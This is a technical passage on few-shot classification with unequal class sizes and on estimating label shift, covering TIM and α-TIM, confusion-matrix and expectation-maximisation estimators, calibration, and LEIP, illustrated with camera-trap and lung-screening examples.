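Assuming equal class sizes helps when the classes really are equal. The four text datasets in the same comparison have balanced or nearly balanced test sets. With one labelled example per class, TIM averages 73.8% accuracy on them, soft k-means 70.6%, and the plain prototype rule 54.6%. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in fourteen categories, TIM averages 94.6% across the different numbers of labels, while no inductive method exceeds 76.3%.

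TIM is the most accurate method with each of the three sentence encoders, and it beats Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' method on the text datasets by 1.6 points on average. Not all of that lead comes from TIM's preference for equal classes. Their method relies on variation that the classes share, and there is less of it in sentence encoders than in image encoders. Still, removing TIM's preference would be a mistake on data that someone has deliberately balanced.

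The accuracy lost to a wrong guess about class proportions also depends on how strictly the method enforces that guess. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tests a mildly enforced guess on sound recordings, using CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP that matches sounds with text descriptions. The method estimates a centre for each class from the batch, then classifies each clip by giving equal weight to that estimate and to CLAP's original prediction from the class name. Like k-means, the formula has no class weights, but no term forces the class totals to match.

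The test used batches of 200 clips from ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds with 50 classes. With equal expected class sizes, the method improved on CLAP's direct predictions by 4.9 points. The gain was 3.5 points at a nominal ratio of 5 to 1 between the largest and smallest class, and 3.1 at 20 to 1. This decline is smaller than any that PT-MAP or the original TIM showed, but the batches were also less unequal than the ratios suggest. Each batch came from a pool of 400 clips with eight per class, so no class could have more than eight of the 200, which is twice an equal share. In the camera-trap batch, by comparison, deer have 2.3 times an equal share and make up almost half of the photographs.

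### How realistic are the batches?

Random class sizes are closer to practice than 15 images of every class, but the Dirichlet protocol is still a simplification. The five values of a are equal, so each class has an average share of 20% over many tasks. Equal proportions are therefore the best guess before seeing a batch, even though they are wrong for almost every batch. In a real forest, deer may outnumber lynxes every month, and an ecologist could use last year's counts to make a better guess. The protocol does not measure how much a method could gain from such knowledge.

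A common alternative to Dirichlet draws is a long-tailed set of proportions, in which each class is smaller than the one before by a constant factor. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) uses long-tailed proportions to test robustness to severe imbalance, and Dirichlet draws to test adaptation when the proportions are highly uncertain. It shuffles the order of the classes in the long-tailed proportions so that a method can't rely on one class usually being common.

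Researchers disagree more sharply about missing classes. Veilleux and colleagues chose a = 2 to avoid batches with a single class, whereas Martin and colleagues regard batches with few of the possible classes as normal, as with photographs taken on a phone at one moment, frames of a video, or the pixels of a single image. In their tests, up to 227 classes have labelled examples, but only a small, unknown subset appears in the batch. They sample uniformly from all the images in that subset, so the class sizes follow the dataset. Zanella and colleagues add the example of satellite images, where one area may contain no examples of some land types, and test six ranges, from one to four classes per batch up to all of them. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also varies the number of classes present. A Dirichlet test with five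 classes and a = 2 almost never produces a batch with so few of the possible classes, so its results probably understate the lost accuracy for anyone who starts with a long list of classes.

The protocol changes only the class proportions. The deer in equal and unequal batches come from the same pool of images, so the appearance of each class stays the same on average. This isolates the effect of class sizes, but a real change of site or season often alters both proportions and appearance. According to *RLSbench* (2023), even a shift in how common a disease is, the textbook example of label shift, can violate the assumption that appearance stays fixed. Class proportions barely change in standard benchmarks for changes in appearance, so *RLSbench* resamples those benchmarks to create shifts in both.

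### What accuracy leaves out

Both comparisons measure accuracy as the share of examples labeled correctly, so a class with 35 images counts 17.5 times as much as a class with two. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a more extreme example, in which one class is a hundred times as common as the other and a classifier that always predicts the common class scores 99%.

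The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages recall (the share of a class's examples that get the right label) over the classes. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) gives an example with an accuracy of 68.9% and a balanced accuracy of 61.5%. Balanced accuracy is lower because the classifier does worse on some small classes.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. For example, on the camera-trap batch, one classifier labels every photograph correctly except the two lynxes, while another has perfect features but must put 15 photographs in each class.

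| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Lynxes found | Photographs labelled "lynx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only the lynxes | 97% | 80% | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Forces equal classes | 67% | 84% | 2 of 2 | 15 |

Accuracy per photograph counts all 25 deer and boar that forced balance misclassifies as full errors, while balanced accuracy gives these errors much less weight. Some of the losses that Veilleux and colleagues measured for PT-MAP would probably be smaller under balanced accuracy, but that measure does not directly penalise the 13 photographs wrongly labelled as lynx.

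Separate scores for large and small classes are more informative than either average. Zhou and Wang split their 50 sounds into a more common half and a rarer half. At the 20 to 1 ratio, their method improved accuracy on both halves, from 90.7% to 93.1% on the common sounds and from 85.8% to 90.7% on the rare ones.

The right measure depends on what the ecologist does with the labels. If she wants to find every lynx, she can easily look through 15 photographs to get two. But if she wants to know how common lynxes are, a count of 15 when the true number is 2 would badly mislead her.

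## Can the class proportions be estimated before classifying?

Counting the labels that an ordinary inductive classifier assigns gives the ecologist a better estimate of her batch's class proportions than forced balance does, but the count is still biased. For example, it gave about 27 deer and 7 lynxes instead of 35 and 2. This bias follows from the classifier's error rates, so anyone who knows those rates can largely correct it. Epidemiologists were correcting screening test results this way by 1966, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) acknowledge in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

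An estimate of the class proportions can be useful in itself. For example, Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, note that a cheap, inaccurate COVID-19 test may be no good for diagnosing one person but can still be used to estimate how many people are infected. The estimate can also be used to correct the individual labels, which is simple once the proportions are known.

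### Correcting a prediction when the proportions are known

A classifier's probability for a class reflects what the image shows and how common the class was in training. Let ρₖ be the share of class k in the training data and πₖ its share in the test batch. Bayes' rule, applied to the training data and rearranged, gives the appearance of class k:

p(x|k) = p_train(k|x) · p_train(x) / ρₖ

Applied to the test batch, the same rule gives the probability that the classifier ought to report:

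p_test(k|x) = p(x|k) · πₖ / p_test(x)

Under label shift, p(x|k) is the same in both places, so the first line can go into the second:

p_test(k|x) = p_train(k|x) · (πₖ/ρₖ) · p_train(x)/p_test(x)

The last factor is the same for every class. Dividing by the sum over the classes therefore removes it, and for image i with original probabilities pᵢₖ the corrected ones are

p′ᵢₖ = pᵢₖ (πₖ/ρₖ) / Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (πⱼ/ρⱼ)

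The correction multiplies each class's probability by that class's test share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It needs no retraining.

Suppose a classifier for a lung disease is trained on X-rays from equal numbers of ill and healthy people, then used to screen a population in which 10% are ill. Each class's score is multiplied by its new proportion divided by its training proportion, which is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "ill" and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "healthy". An X-ray with a score of 0.6 for illness gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "ill" and 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 for "healthy", so the rescaled probability of illness is 0.12/0.84, or about 0.14. In this population, illness is more likely than not only if the original score is above 0.9.

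### Solving for the proportions with known error rates

The screening programme does not know that 10% of its patients are ill. But the researchers set aside some labelled X-rays before training, and on those the classifier flagged 90% of the ill people (the hit rate) and 20% of the healthy ones (the false-alarm rate). If ill and healthy lungs look the same in the new population, both rates still hold there. Let π be the unknown share of ill patients. The classifier should then flag a share of 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π). It flags 270 of the first 1,000 patients, so

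0.27 = 0.2 + 0.7π

and π is 0.1. In general, the estimate is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

With K classes, the error rates fill a table called the confusion matrix. Its entry Cⱼₖ is the share of class-k examples that the classifier labels j. If rⱼ is the share of the test batch with the label j, then

rⱼ = Σₖ Cⱼₖ πₖ for every class j

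This is a system of K linear equations with K unknowns, and inverting the matrix solves it. Lipton and colleagues call the method black-box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs. They prove that the estimates converge to the true proportions as the labelled set and the test batch grow, if the appearance of each class stays the same, the training data contains every class in the batch, and the confusion matrix is invertible. The estimates converge because the measured error rates and label shares approach their true values by the law of large numbers, and a small error in an invertible matrix causes only a small error in its inverse.

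The classifier does not need to be accurate or to output correct probabilities. It may label most foxes "badger", as long as it labels badgers "badger" at a different rate. If it gives each label to foxes and badgers at the same rates, the matrix has two identical columns and therefore no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, which loses their separate proportions but keeps the estimates for the other classes.

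An inaccurate classifier makes the estimate noisier. In the lung example, dividing by 0.7 turns a one-point error in the flagged share into a 1.4-point error in the estimate. With a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, the divisor would be 0.2 and the same error would become five points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues derive for K classes behaves similarly. It grows as the matrix gets closer to having no inverse, and shrinks with more labelled and unlabelled examples. It also grows with the size of the shift, so they recommend training on equal numbers of each class when the test proportions are unknown.

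### Expectation-maximisation

The confusion-matrix method treats an X-ray with a score of 0.51 and one with 0.99 alike, since both count as flagged. Expectation-maximisation uses the scores themselves. It starts from a circular problem. Correcting the predictions requires the class proportions, and averaging the corrected predictions would give the proportions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, go round the circle until the numbers stop changing. They begin with the training shares, πₖ = ρₖ, and alternate between two steps:

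1. Expectation: correct every prediction with the current proportions, p′ᵢₖ = pᵢₖ (πₖ/ρₖ) / Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (πⱼ/ρⱼ).
2. Maximisation: set each proportion to the average of the corrected predictions, πₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ p′ᵢₖ.

Suppose the lung classifier reports only whether it flags an X-ray. In the training population, 82% of flagged people are ill (0.45 of 0.55) and 11% of unflagged people are (0.05 of 0.45), so the classifier uses these as its probabilities of illness. The loop starts by assuming that 50% of patients are ill. Averaging the uncorrected predictions over the 270 flagged and 730 unflagged patients gives 30%. Correcting the predictions with that estimate and averaging again gives 22%, then 17%, and after ten rounds the estimate is 10.8%. Further rounds bring it closer to 10%, the answer that the linear equation gave in one step.

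The loop climbs a definite hill. The probability of seeing image i in the test batch is Σₖ πₖ p(xᵢ|k), and by Bayes' rule p(xᵢ|k) is proportional to pᵢₖ/ρₖ. So, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood of the whole batch is

ℓ(π) = Σᵢ log Σₖ (πₖ/ρₖ) pᵢₖ

Each round raises ℓ or leaves it unchanged. Saerens and colleagues warned that the loop might get stuck at a local maximum, although they never saw it happen. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) that it cannot. The inner sum is linear in the proportions, so its logarithm is concave, and so is ℓ, which is a sum of these logarithms. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so the loop can start from any proportions that are all above zero, and any standard convex optimiser can replace it. Several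 sets of proportions can still tie for the maximum if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two classes, training a small neural network on 500 examples of each. On test sets of 1,000 in which one class made up 10%, expectation-maximisation estimated that share at 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix at 18.1%. Correcting the predictions with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. The confusion matrix may have been less accurate partly because they measured its error rates on the training set, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new data. Lipton and colleagues measure them on separate data.

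They also used three medical datasets, with equal classes in training and a 20% share for one class in testing.

| Dataset | Estimate by expectation-maximisation | Estimate by confusion matrix | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after expectation-maximisation | Accuracy with the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
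| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Estimates that are off by four or five points still recover most of the possible gain here. The correction helps little on the breast-cancer data, where the network was already confident and mostly right.

### Testing for a shift before correcting

If the proportions have not changed, a correction can only add noise. On the artificial data with equal classes in training and testing, it lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore compare the likelihood of the batch under the estimated proportions with its likelihood under the training proportions. If the proportions are the same, twice the difference of the log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of classes. In their experiment, the difference was significant in all ten runs at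 every unequal mix, from 10% to 90%, and in none at 50%.

Lipton and colleagues offer a test that uses only predicted labels. Under the three conditions for their estimator, the true class proportions are the same in training and testing if and only if the predicted ones are. Any standard two-sample test can therefore be used to compare the classifier's outputs on unseen labelled data with its outputs on the batch. For example, the lung classifier should flag 55% of patients in a population that is half ill, so it would be very unlikely to flag only 27 of 100 by chance.

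The test was tried on handwritten digits after some of the fives were removed from the training and validation data. With half of them gone, it detected the change more often than a leading test that compares the images directly, and its power rose as the classifier got better. Tests on images are weak because each image has hundreds of dimensions, one per pixel, whereas a prediction is a single value.

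A significant result shows only that something has changed. A new scanner could also change how often the classifier flags a patient, and the test would detect that as readily as a change in the disease rate.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 60% of the X-rays with a score of 0.6 come from ill people. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. The confusion-matrix method still works with overconfident classifiers because it measures their error rates directly, but expectation-maximisation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated.

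Suppose the lung classifier reports 95% for flagged patients and 3% for the others, when the true figures in the training population are 82% and 11%. Its labels are as accurate as before, but the likelihood for the same 270 flags in 1,000 patients now peaks at a share of 24% instead of 10%. The more extreme the scores, the less the correction can move them. In the limit of scores of 0 and 1, the loop returns 27%, the share of patients the classifier flagged. More patients would not help, because the peak would stay in the wrong place.

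*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true class proportions if the classifier meets two conditions. It must be calibrated in the strict sense that P(y = k | f(x)) = fₖ(x) for every class k, where f(x) is its whole vector of class probabilities, and its confusion matrix, built from those probabilities, must be invertible. Calibration alone is not enough, because a classifier that ignores the image and always reports the training proportions is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about the batch.

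They also split the error of the estimate into two parts. One comes from the limited batch size and shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. The other is proportional to the calibration error and doesn't shrink as the batch grows. In a simple example with two symmetric classes, the second part is also proportional to how far the proportions have moved, so miscalibration does the most harm when the shift is large and a correction matters most.

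The same analysis explains why expectation-maximisation on calibrated scores beats the confusion-matrix method in experiments, even though the confusion-matrix method has guarantees that need no calibration. Garg and colleagues note that replacing each score with "flagged" or "not flagged", and then reading the true frequencies off the confusion matrix, is itself a crude way to calibrate a classifier, because it treats a score of 0.51 like a score of 0.99. When they ran maximum likelihood on scores coarsened this way, its accuracy fell to about that of the confusion-matrix method, so the advantage must come from the finer scores and not from the likelihood. With the finer scores, the squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

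In practice, engineers calibrate a trained network on a labelled validation set. The most popular technique, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw scores by one number T, which makes an overconfident network more cautious. Alexandari and colleagues found that this is not enough for estimating proportions, possibly because the calibrated probabilities still favour some classes systematically. Their version adds a constant bₖ for each class:

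pₖ ∝ exp(lₖ/T + bₖ)

where lₖ is the raw score of class k. A network that overrates deer in every photograph then gets a lower constant for deer, which no choice of T could achieve.

### How many examples are enough?

The screening programme's estimate of 10% comes from 1,000 patients, and its standard error is about two percentage points even if the two error rates are exactly right. With 100 patients, the standard error would be more than six points. If the classifier flagged only 15 of the 100, the formula would give (0.15 − 0.2)/0.7, or −7%. About one in twenty batches of 100 from this population would give a negative estimate.

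When Lipton and colleagues use the estimates as weights in retraining, they set negative values to zero. Ziegler and Czyż instead put a prior distribution on the proportions and the error rates, and compute which values are plausible given the data. With a flat prior and known error rates, 15 flags in 100 patients imply a 95% probability that the disease rate is below about 9%. If the classifier cannot distinguish two classes, the range for their shares stays wide. In simulations with five classes, 1,000 labelled examples and 500 unlabelled ones, the best single estimate from their model was about as accurate as the older estimators, so the main benefit is having a range instead of one misleading number.

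Saerens and colleagues concluded that the size of the test set has little effect, because the average estimate barely changed when they cut the set from 1,000 cases to 100. But these are averages over ten runs, which don't show how much single estimates vary, and someone with one batch has only a single estimate.

The scatter is a serious problem for the ecologist. Suppose she knew her classifier's error rates exactly, and it identified two-thirds of each species correctly and spread its mistakes evenly over the other species. The corrected count would be 35 give or take 6 for deer, enough to show that they dominate, but 2 give or take 4 for lynxes, so she could not tell whether the batch contains any.

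She does not know the error rates either. A confusion matrix for five species has 20 free entries, and she has only one or five labelled photographs per species, which the classifier has already used to build its prototypes. Estimating the proportions first is therefore much better suited to a trained classifier with plenty of validation data, such as the clinic's, than to a few-shot task. Few-shot methods usually estimate the proportions during classification instead.

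A large number of classes causes similar trouble even with more data. In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani ran expectation-maximisation on a large public dataset with several kinds of classifier. It improved both the estimates and the predictions only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. Otherwise it often failed to converge and made the results worse. This is consistent with the proof that the likelihood has no lesser peaks. The loop still heads for the highest point, but it may take many rounds to get there, and that point may be far from the truth. Even in the two-class lung example, ten rounds were not quite enough.

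### What an unlabelled batch cannot settle

Both estimators assume that each class looks the same as in training, and the batch can offer little evidence of whether it does. Suppose the screening programme moves to another town, and the classifier flags 36% of the patients there. With the old error rates, 0.36 = 0.2 + 0.7π, so 23% of the patients are ill. But the town may also have an older scanner, whose grainy pictures raise the false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 0.3. Then 0.36 = 0.3 + 0.6π, and 10% are ill. The change could also be a strict covariate shift, in which the mix of X-rays is different but a flagged X-ray is as likely to come from an ill patient as it was in training.

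| What has changed | Share of patients who are ill | Chance that a flagged patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Only the disease rate | 23% | 57% |
| The disease rate, and the false-alarm rate to 0.3 | 10% | 25% |
| The mix of X-rays, but not what a flag means | 37% | 82% |

All three rows predict the same 36%, so even a million more unlabelled X-rays would not help to choose between them. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) states more generally that the training data and the unlabelled batch contain no information about how labels relate to inputs in the new place, so the ratio between test and training proportions cannot be identified without an added assumption.

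Knowledge of the subject can justify assuming label shift. Lipton and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable where the class causes the input, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray. An epidemic makes more people ill without changing what the illness looks like. A new scanner breaks the assumption even though the disease still causes the shadows, because the scanner changes how they look.

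A classifier's fine-grained scores can sometimes be used to detect a false label shift assumption. Under label shift, the scores in the batch are a mixture of the training scores of the ill and of the healthy. Lipton and colleagues propose a check of this kind, reweighting the training data by the estimated proportions and comparing its features with those of the batch. A gap larger than chance would produce means that more than the proportions has changed. A match is weaker evidence, because a change in appearance can imitate a change in proportions, as the false-alarm rate of 0.3 does here. Labels are a more direct test, since about a hundred patients known to be healthy would be enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.3 from one of 0.2 with reasonable confidence.

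Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, relax the assumption for one kind of change. If the training data records another factor that affects the images, such as the patient group, they treat each combination of class and factor as its own class and run expectation-maximisation on the combinations. Then only the appearance of each combination must stay the same. In the lung example, this would help if both types of scanner had appeared in training and only their frequency had changed. On a chest X-ray dataset, when the link between factor and disease changed strongly, the adapted classifier did better than classifiers trained to ignore the factor. Sun and colleagues say the method is unlikely to help with covariate shift that has other causes, such as a scanner the classifier has never met.

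### Borrowing strength from similar classes

Confusion matrices become hard to estimate when there are many classes, and Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, tries to make up for scarce data with knowledge about which classes resemble each other. Kimura links each class to a few classes whose names have similar CLIP text vectors. If θₖ is the logarithm of class k's share, up to a constant, and Wⱼₖ is the strength of the link between classes j and k, the prior probability of a set of proportions is proportional to

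exp(−(τ/2) Σ Wⱼₖ (θⱼ − θₖ)²)

where the sum runs over the linked pairs and τ sets how strongly the links pull. The same graph also smooths the columns of the confusion matrix. The method then combines the prior with the counts and produces a range of plausible proportions, as Ziegler and Czyż do without the graph.

Kimura tested it on three image collections, each with equally sized training classes, 5,000 labelled validation images and 10,000 test images. For CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, each class's column of 100 error rates is estimated from only 50 validation images. The error in the table is the sum of the differences between estimated and true shares over all classes.

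| Method on CIFAR-100 | Error of the estimated shares | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | 1.62 | 69.0% |
| Expectation-maximisation | 2.10 | 63.2% |
| Maximum likelihood as in Garg and colleagues | 0.71 | 73.4% |
| Graph-smoothed estimator | 0.22 | 78.3% |

Two lists of shares can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so 2.10 cannot be right if the estimated shares add up to 1. Expectation-maximisation and the maximum-likelihood method maximise the same likelihood, so the gap between them must come from calibration, tuning or stopping too early. The large lead over both is therefore less certain than it looks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the lead over maximum likelihood is smaller, with an error of 0.025 against 0.052 and an accuracy of 84.4% against 81.2%.

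The prior also adds the assumption that similar classes are about equally common. Domestic cats and lynxes look alike, but a camera trap near a village will photograph many more cats, and the graph would pull the lynx estimate upwards. Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong graph shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, so it is less of a concern with 10,000 test images than with 75.

### An estimator that starts from the easy cases

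LEIP, from *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, replaces the averaging in expectation-maximisation with a single pass through the batch. It first accepts the labels of the most confident predictions and uses the class shares among them as a starting estimate. The validation set determines the size of this group. If the classifier recognises 70% of the examples in its worst class, LEIP starts with the most confident 70% of the batch. It then goes through the remaining examples from most to least confident, corrects each prediction with the current shares, adds the resulting label to the count and updates the shares. At the end it corrects the whole batch once more and counts the labels.

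LEIP uses only the top label of each corrected prediction, so the probabilities only need to be accurate enough to get that label right. The experiments use CIFAR-10, with 50 Dirichlet draws per setting. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratio πₖ/ρₖ, in thousandths, for a = 0.1 and 2,500 validation images. The confusion-matrix column uses a penalty that limits large swings in the estimates.

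| Calibration | Confusion matrix | Expectation-maximisation | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Temperature and a constant per class | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| A scale and a constant per class | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Counting the predicted labels gives an error of 50.1. The confusion-matrix method hardly depends on calibration and is the best choice without calibration, as the theory suggests. Expectation-maximisation and LEIP do better than the confusion-matrix method once the calibration includes a constant for each class. LEIP beats expectation-maximisation in every row here, but on handwritten digits it was slightly worse without these constants.

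The differences are small in practice. Each class makes up about 10% of the training data, so a mean squared error of 3.16 thousandths means a typical estimated share is off by about 0.6 percentage points, and LEIP's 2.07 thousandths means about 0.5. These test sets contain thousands of images.

With a small batch, LEIP can rule out a class permanently. If none of the confident predictions is a lynx, the starting share of lynxes is zero. The correction then multiplies every lynx probability by zero, so no photograph can be labelled a lynx and the share stays at zero. A small minimum share for every class would prevent this. Expectation-maximisation avoids the problem because it starts from the training shares and counts partial probabilities.

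### Good estimates do not guarantee better labels

LEIP also tested whether its estimates improved the predictions. At a = 0.1, correcting the predictions raised accuracy slightly but lowered the average recall over the classes by a clear margin. At larger values of a, accuracy barely changed. The paper concludes that adjusting classifiers to new proportions does not work consistently, even when the estimates are good. The estimates are also commonly used to retrain the classifier with more weight on classes that have become common. This works no better with deep networks, because the effect of the weights fades during training.

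Recall can fall even when the corrected probabilities are exactly right, because choosing the likeliest label for each patient treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. For example, the version of the lung classifier that only flags or does not flag labels 270 of 1,000 patients ill before the correction. After it is corrected with the true disease rate of 10%, a flagged patient has a 33% chance of being ill, so "healthy" is the likelier label for everyone. Accuracy rises from 81% to 90%, but the classifier no longer finds any ill patients, and balanced accuracy falls from 85% to 50%.

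This also helps explain why the effect is small at larger values of a. A correction changes a label only if the original probabilities were close enough for the ratio of shares to reverse their order. With mild shifts the ratios are near 1, and a network that classifies most images correctly gives few of them nearly equal probabilities for the top two classes.

A hospital can keep the corrected probabilities and change its rule for referring patients. If it considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should refer every patient whose chance of illness is above 10%. The corrected classifier gives the 270 patients whom the original classifier flagged a 33% chance of illness and the others about 1.4%, so the hospital would refer the same 270 and could tell them that two in three of them are probably healthy.

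## Does a looser penalty on the predicted proportions help?

The ecologist has too few labels to estimate her class proportions before she classifies. She could instead keep TIM's preference for equal classes but weaken it, most simply by lowering λ, the weight of the marginal entropy in TIM's loss. Veilleux and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy of about 18 points on unequal classes. Retuning λ from the value that Boudiaf and colleagues chose for balanced benchmarks cut the drop to about 4 points.

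Lowering λ weakens the marginal term's useful and harmful effects by the same factor. In the camera-trap batch, the term protects against collapse by favouring the true labelling over one in which every photograph is a deer, by 1.30λ. It also does harm by favouring five groups of 15 photographs over the true labelling, by 0.31λ. The protection is 4.2 times the harm at any λ, so a λ small enough to make the harm negligible also gives up most of the protection. The best value is therefore a compromise that depends on the data. Veilleux and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply when λ is badly chosen.

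### A penalty with a different shape

Their own method, α-TIM, changes the shape of the penalty instead of its weight. It starts from a generalised logarithm with a parameter α:

log_α(x) = (x^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

The subscript α is a parameter, not the base of the logarithm. When α is close to 1, x^(1−α) is approximately 1 + (1 − α) log x, so the formula tends to the ordinary log x. When α is above 1, the formula never exceeds 1/(α − 1), however large x is.

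The KL divergence can be written as −Σₖ pₖ log(qₖ/pₖ). Putting the generalised logarithm in place of the ordinary one gives the Tsallis α-divergence:

D_α(p‖q) = −Σₖ pₖ log_α(qₖ/pₖ) = (1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

Like the KL divergence, it is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. At α = 1 it is the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it is the chi-square distance that statisticians use to compare counts. The same substitution in the Shannon entropy, Σₖ pₖ log(1/pₖ), gives the α-entropy:

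H_α(p) = (1 − Σₖ pₖ^α) / (α − 1)

At α = 2, this is the chance that two photographs drawn at random from the batch, with replacement, have different labels. If q is the uniform distribution u, the two formulas combine into

H_α(p) = log_α(K) − K^(1−α) D_α(p‖u)

The first term is constant and the divergence is never negative, so the α-entropy is highest at equal proportions for every positive α, just as the Shannon entropy is. α-TIM still favours equal class proportions in this sense. The value of α affects how quickly the entropy falls as the proportions move away from equality.

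The table gives the α-entropy of three labellings of the camera-trap batch.

| Labelling | α = 1 (Shannon) | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 photographs per species | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.250 |
| The true labels | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.244 |
| Every photograph a deer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true labelling has 81% of the maximum entropy at α = 1, 85% at α = 2 and 98% at α = 5, while the collapsed labelling has zero entropy at every α. The protection against collapse is 4.2 times the harm at α = 1, as before, and rises to 5.6 times at α = 2 and 44 times at α = 5.

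α-TIM uses the new entropy both for the batch as a whole and for each image:

I_α = H_α(p̂) − (1/n) Σᵢ H_α(pᵢ) = [(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ^α − Σₖ p̂ₖ^α] / (α − 1)

L = CE − I_α

The loss no longer has a weight λ, so α alone controls the balance term. As α approaches 1, the loss becomes TIM's loss with λ = 1.

### How hard the penalty pulls

Gradient descent responds to the slope of a loss, and Veilleux and colleagues explain their method with the slopes in a case with two classes. Let p be the predicted share of the first class and let l be its raw score, or logit, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−l)). The slope of each entropy with respect to l is

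Shannon entropy: p(1 − p) log((1 − p)/p)

α-entropy: −p(1 − p) · (α/(α − 1)) · (p^(α−1) − (1 − p)^(α−1))

Both are zero at p = 50% and negative above it, so raising the entropy pulls the score back down. At p = 70%, the pull is 0.21 × 0.85, or about 0.18, for the Shannon entropy and 0.21 × 1.25 × (0.240 − 0.008), or about 0.06, for α = 5. With α = 5, weaker evidence is therefore enough to keep the prediction at 70%. At p = 90%, the pull is still 0.20 for the Shannon entropy and 0.07 for α = 5, so the penalty still opposes the one-class solution.

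This example understates the method's advantage, though. Between 55% and 95%, the pull at α = 5 is always about a third of the Shannon pull, so a lower λ would have nearly the same effect. The advantage is clearer with more classes. In the camera-trap batch, moving a little of the predicted share from deer to lynx at the true proportions raises the Shannon entropy by 2.9 per unit of share and the α = 5 entropy by 0.06, which is 48 times less. If the classifier had drifted to 95% deer with the rest split evenly, the figures would be 4.3 and 1.0, and the pull at α = 5 would be only about four times weaker. Lowering λ on the Shannon penalty can't match both reductions, because it weakens the pull by the same factor at all proportions.

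### What α-TIM gains, and where the gain comes from

On mini-ImageNet with five labelled images per class and unequal class sizes (a = 2), α-TIM reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for TIM with a retuned λ and 80.1% for SimpleShot, the inductive rule. α-TIM led SimpleShot by 4.4 points with one labelled image per class and by 1.8 with twenty. It was the only transductive method in the study that beat the inductive baselines throughout.

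A stronger inductive method might have been a harder test of α-TIM. With one labelled image per class, DeepEMD, which compares images region by region, scored 65.9% to 68.8% depending on its version, while α-TIM on ordinary features scored 67.4%. But when Veilleux and colleagues ran α-TIM on DeepEMD's richer features, it scored 68.9% to 72.6%, three to four points above DeepEMD itself.

α-TIM changes two terms at once, so these gains may not come from the looser penalty on the predicted proportions. An appendix of the same paper separates the two changes. The table gives accuracy on mini-ImageNet with the ResNet-18 encoder and a = 2.

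| Loss on the unlabelled images | One label per class | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, without the marginal term | 42.2% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| Shannon, with it (TIM, λ retuned) | 67.3% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| α-entropy, without the marginal term | 48.4% | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| α-entropy, with it (α-TIM) | 67.4% | 82.5% | 85.9% |

With one label per class, removing the marginal term lowers accuracy by 19 to 25 points, presumably because five labelled images cannot stop the prototypes from drifting towards collapse. The choice of entropy for this term hardly matters, since α-TIM is only 0.1 points better than TIM with a tuned λ. Its lead with one label is at most 0.9 points across the study's five combinations of dataset and encoder.

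With five labels, α-TIM scores 2.7 points higher than TIM. Almost all of this lead remains without any marginal term, because it comes from the other change, the α-entropy of the individual predictions. Adding the looser marginal term gains at most 0.3 points on any of the five combinations. With ten labels, the looser term barely lowers the score, but the Shannon marginal term lowers TIM's score by 1.8 to 3.2 points even with a tuned weight, so the weight that did best on the validation tasks was not the best one for the test tasks.

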